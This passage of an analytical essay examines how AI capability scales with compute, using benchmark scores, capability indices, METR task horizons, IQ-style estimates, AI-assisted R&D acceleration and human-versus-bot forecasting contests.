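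Ord thinks scaling has mattered anyway because developers had so much room to spend more. A big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before, and a system able to do more than half of all human work would be worth almost any cost. Revenue may also rise much faster than accuracy. If it rises faster than compute, each extra dollar earns more than the last, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. A good enough model might also find better algorithms by itself. Progress can thus be fast even when each dollar buys little improvement. Ord leaves open how much a gain in accuracy is worth, which depends partly on which of three common measures one uses.

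### Percentage scores

Most tests of language models give a score from 0% to 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, and Fogelson and colleagues offer an explanation based on loss. Suppose an answer consists of many tokens and every one has to be right. The chance of a correct answer is then the product of the chances for each token, which gives

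accuracy = e^(−reducible loss × number of tokens)

Reducible loss here means the part of a model's loss that more compute can remove. By a widely used estimate, halving it takes about 90 times the training compute. A model that scores 10% would reach 32% with 90 times the compute, and each further 90-fold increase would take it to 56%, 75%, 87% and then 93%. The gains in score grow at first and then shrink, although the reducible loss halves every time.

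When accuracy is close to 100%, halving the loss halves the share of wrong answers. Each further halving cuts the failure rate by the same proportion but adds fewer correct answers than the last, so a developer who tracks only accuracy sees progress slow. On this estimate, going from 99% to 99.9% would take about 3 million times the compute.

The explanation predicts the right shape but greatly overestimates the compute needed for progress. It implies that a model would need about 500 million times the compute to go from 10% to 90%, yet real tests go from hard to nearly solved within a few years. Average loss on ordinary text is probably a bad guide to how well a model predicts the few tokens that a mathematical proof or a program depends on. Developers also train models directly on such problems, which can raise scores without improving text prediction much.

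### Indices built from many tests

A single test can't follow progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Their formula gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

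This is the Elo formula with the test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and only the difference between the two matters. The slope, which Elo doesn't have, measures how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. As in Elo, the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues fix them using WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test.

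The formula does not include compute, but capability still rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, the researchers measured the slope using three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by one recipe. Capability rose by an average of 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

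The index converts into a different compute exponent for each test. On WinoGrande, ten times the compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by only about 1.5, which gives an exponent of 0.17. WinoGrande offers two choices per question, so guessing keeps weak models' scores high and flattens the curve. On a test with three times the slope, the exponent would be 0.5. A language model therefore seems to have an exponent for each thing it is tested on, whereas a board game has one for a given method and kind of compute.

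A single capability index also hides differences between models, so a lead on the index doesn't guarantee a lead on any particular job. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Jones had a similar concern about Hex, where program A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

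Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates regularly. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, ten times the training compute corresponds to roughly 10 points.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time people take. It times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's task horizon.

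Whitfill and colleagues compared horizons within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon grows as training compute to the power of about 0.45. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 4.6 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 160 times. Ho and colleagues matched their capability index to METR's horizons. Combining that match with their Llama slope gives an exponent of 0.62, so doubling the horizon takes only about three times the compute.

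Both values are close to the 0.55 that Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four. The resemblance probably means little, since one exponent describes odds of winning and the other minutes of work. The evidence for the horizon exponent is also weak. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, estimated some horizons from other tests, and saw signs that the curve flattens at the top. When they allowed for flattening, a slowdown in compute delayed week-long horizons by seven years instead of two.

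The formula from Sinha and colleagues for the length of a plan shows how tiny improvements per step can lengthen the horizon. For a 50% chance of success, it becomes

number of steps ≈ 0.69 / error rate per step

| Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 69-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 25% |
| 1% | 69 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 71% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 84% |
| 0.125% | 554 | 92% |

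Between the last two rows, success per step rises from 99.75% to 99.875%, a difference that few tests could detect, and the horizon doubles.

If halving the error took 90 times the compute, as the argument from loss implies, doubling the horizon would also take 90 times the compute. Whitfill and colleagues put the increase at 4.6 times. The formula explains why horizons can grow in proportion as errors fall, but something other than average loss must determine how fast they grow. Models may also correct their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for, and a task that takes a person twice as long may not have twice as many steps.

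Fogelson and colleagues plotted horizons beside success rates to show how much two readings of the same trend can differ. They used the same projection in which the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and its advantage over a fixed-budget developer on four-hour tasks peaks around the start of 2028, then shrinks. The table shows values calculated from their formulas for the start of each of four years.

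| Year | Leader's horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Gap in success rate on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7 hours | 37 minutes | 25 points |
| 2028 | 30 hours | 2.3 hours | 47 points |
| 2032 | 3,400 hours | 31 hours | 14 points |
| 2036 | 400,000 hours | 420 hours | 2 points |

By 2036, someone who only needs four-hour tasks done would hardly notice which developer's model they had, while someone with a project of several thousand hours could use only one of them. The gap on one-hour tasks peaks earlier and lower, at 34 points in late 2026. The projection's pace is already out of date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on METR's revised estimates for 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took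 up a sizable share of compute.

Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress will seem to speed up as models cross the 2-to-30-minute range, and an exponent fitted there will be too high for longer tasks.

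### Estimates in human terms

Two rougher estimates translate compute into differences between people. Both use effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were additional hardware.

A 2026 post on LessWrong estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute is equivalent to a gain of about 50 IQ points. According to the post, AI goes from failing most of a typical AI test to solving most of it over roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a typical IQ test question, the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 90% between groups of people about 50 points apart. The estimate treats these two ranges as equal. By this estimate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, which may not be physically possible.

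The author called the figure a guess and gave a range of 25 to 100. A project that gives models unpublished IQ questions found gains of only 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold annually. The author treated this as a lower bound, because models are far better at some kinds of question than others and so take longer to master a whole test. Nobody seems to have directly compared models and people on the same new questions, one question at a time.

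One commenter objected that test makers choose questions that current models mostly fail but may soon solve, so the curves would have much the same shape however fast AI improved. Another asked what the returns to intelligence are. This commenter thought that within the human range they vary by task from slight to exponential, and that some tasks are impossible below a certain level of intelligence. The author agreed that the economic value is hard to estimate.

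That gap matters because the post supports both sides of the dispute. It says intelligence has dramatically decreasing returns to compute, but also that a mind 100 points ahead could reliably win a conflict if it chose the terrain. At 50 points per tenfold increase, a 100-point lead requires 100 times the effective compute. On the 70-point chess curve, the same factor gives odds of only about 14 to 1. The post includes no results from actual contests showing that a 100-point IQ lead gives better odds than that.

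Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* divides the gain differently. It assumes that a developer spends each tenfold increase in effective compute on several things at once: three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better within a profession. An alternative version replaces the standard deviations with a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th.

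The estimate of quality comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming. A rough reading of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero gives two to four standard deviations. Redwood Research says all these estimates have "huge error bars".

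On an IQ scale, 1.2 standard deviations is 18 points, well below 50 and close to the result from the unpublished IQ questions. The comparison is loose because people within a profession vary less than the general population. Redwood's developer also gets more and faster copies for the same compute.

Redwood Research addresses what the extra quality is worth. The best researchers at an AI company appear to get far more out of its computers than the median researcher does, so in that job returns to ability probably don't diminish at the top of the human range. Other professions may reward extra ability much less. There are no people to compare beyond the best human, and Redwood says returns might diminish sharply just past that point.

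### A steep price and rapid progress

In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Even allowing for the revision, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems rose several hundredfold in 14 months. The top score is now so close to the maximum that the test can't measure much further improvement.

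Such speed is compatible with a log-linear curve because the curve shifts over time. It shows how capability rises with compute for a given algorithm, and a better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to 50-fold. Whitfill and colleagues use task horizons and estimate a 3.5-fold fall a year.

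By Ho and colleagues' central figures, a year's progress of 0.55 units would take about 26 times the training compute if algorithms stayed fixed. If better algorithms supply a factor of six, developers need only 4.4 times as much compute, which is close to the actual yearly growth in training compute. Each step would require as steep an increase in compute as Ord says if algorithms didn't improve, but their improvement reduces the increase developers need to less than a fifth of that.

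Ord replies that such refinements only lower the constant in front of the curve, so each further step still multiplies the compute required. This is true if the slope stays the same, but Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales, which would also make the slope steeper. Even with a fixed slope, a constant that keeps falling is enough to sustain progress. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) models a developer who uses the same physical resources every year. Under Lu's formula, if efficiency never improves, the reducible loss falls by 14% in the first decade and 4% in the second. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as it once did for image recognition, the loss falls by 31% and then by 28%, even though the returns to compute diminish just as severely.

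METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on that index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

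On a log-linear index, doubling the pace squares the equivalent yearly increase in compute. If a year of progress at the old pace is equivalent to 26 times the compute, a year at double the pace is equivalent to nearly 700 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, instead argues that researchers with AI assistants have more ideas to test, so a sensible company would also buy more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to research labor raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling the pace takes twice as much of both, or about 3.5 times the labor with compute unchanged. Allowing for the extra experiments brings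 AI's share of the acceleration below half. If this is right, finding better algorithms also takes increasing amounts of compute, and richer developers will find more of them.

The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that a one-time change of method explains why AI models began improving faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support, finding that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A change of method might not be repeated, whereas AI assistance could keep growing as the models improve.

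### Forecasting contests

All these measures score a model on a test. A forecasting contest is closer to a chess match, because people and AI systems predict the same events and are scored once the outcomes are known.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that summer by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

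The reported probability implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could have been several points better despite the tie. Confirming a one-point lead would take around forty times as many questions. The result also depends heavily on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. On the individual leaderboard, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

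The Metaculus Cup also gives little evidence of how large anyone's edge is, because it ranks people and bots on only about fifty questions a season. In one recent round, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called that result a dead heat, given how much luck is involved. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

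Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected those people's predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this method compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline.

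Being better than other forecasters may also not be enough to make money. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. An analysis called *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A bot could improve a lot with more compute and still make no money by betting until it became more accurate than the price. After that, a small further gain might be worth a lot, since the bot could bet on thousands of questions.

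The contests rank finished systems that differ in their models, their software and the information they look up, so their results can't be used to estimate a compute exponent for forecasting. To measure one, testers would have to run the same bot on the same questions with one, ten and a hundred times the compute, using enough questions to detect differences of a point or two. Scoring each version against the market price as well as against the other versions would show whether the extra skill could be turned into profit.
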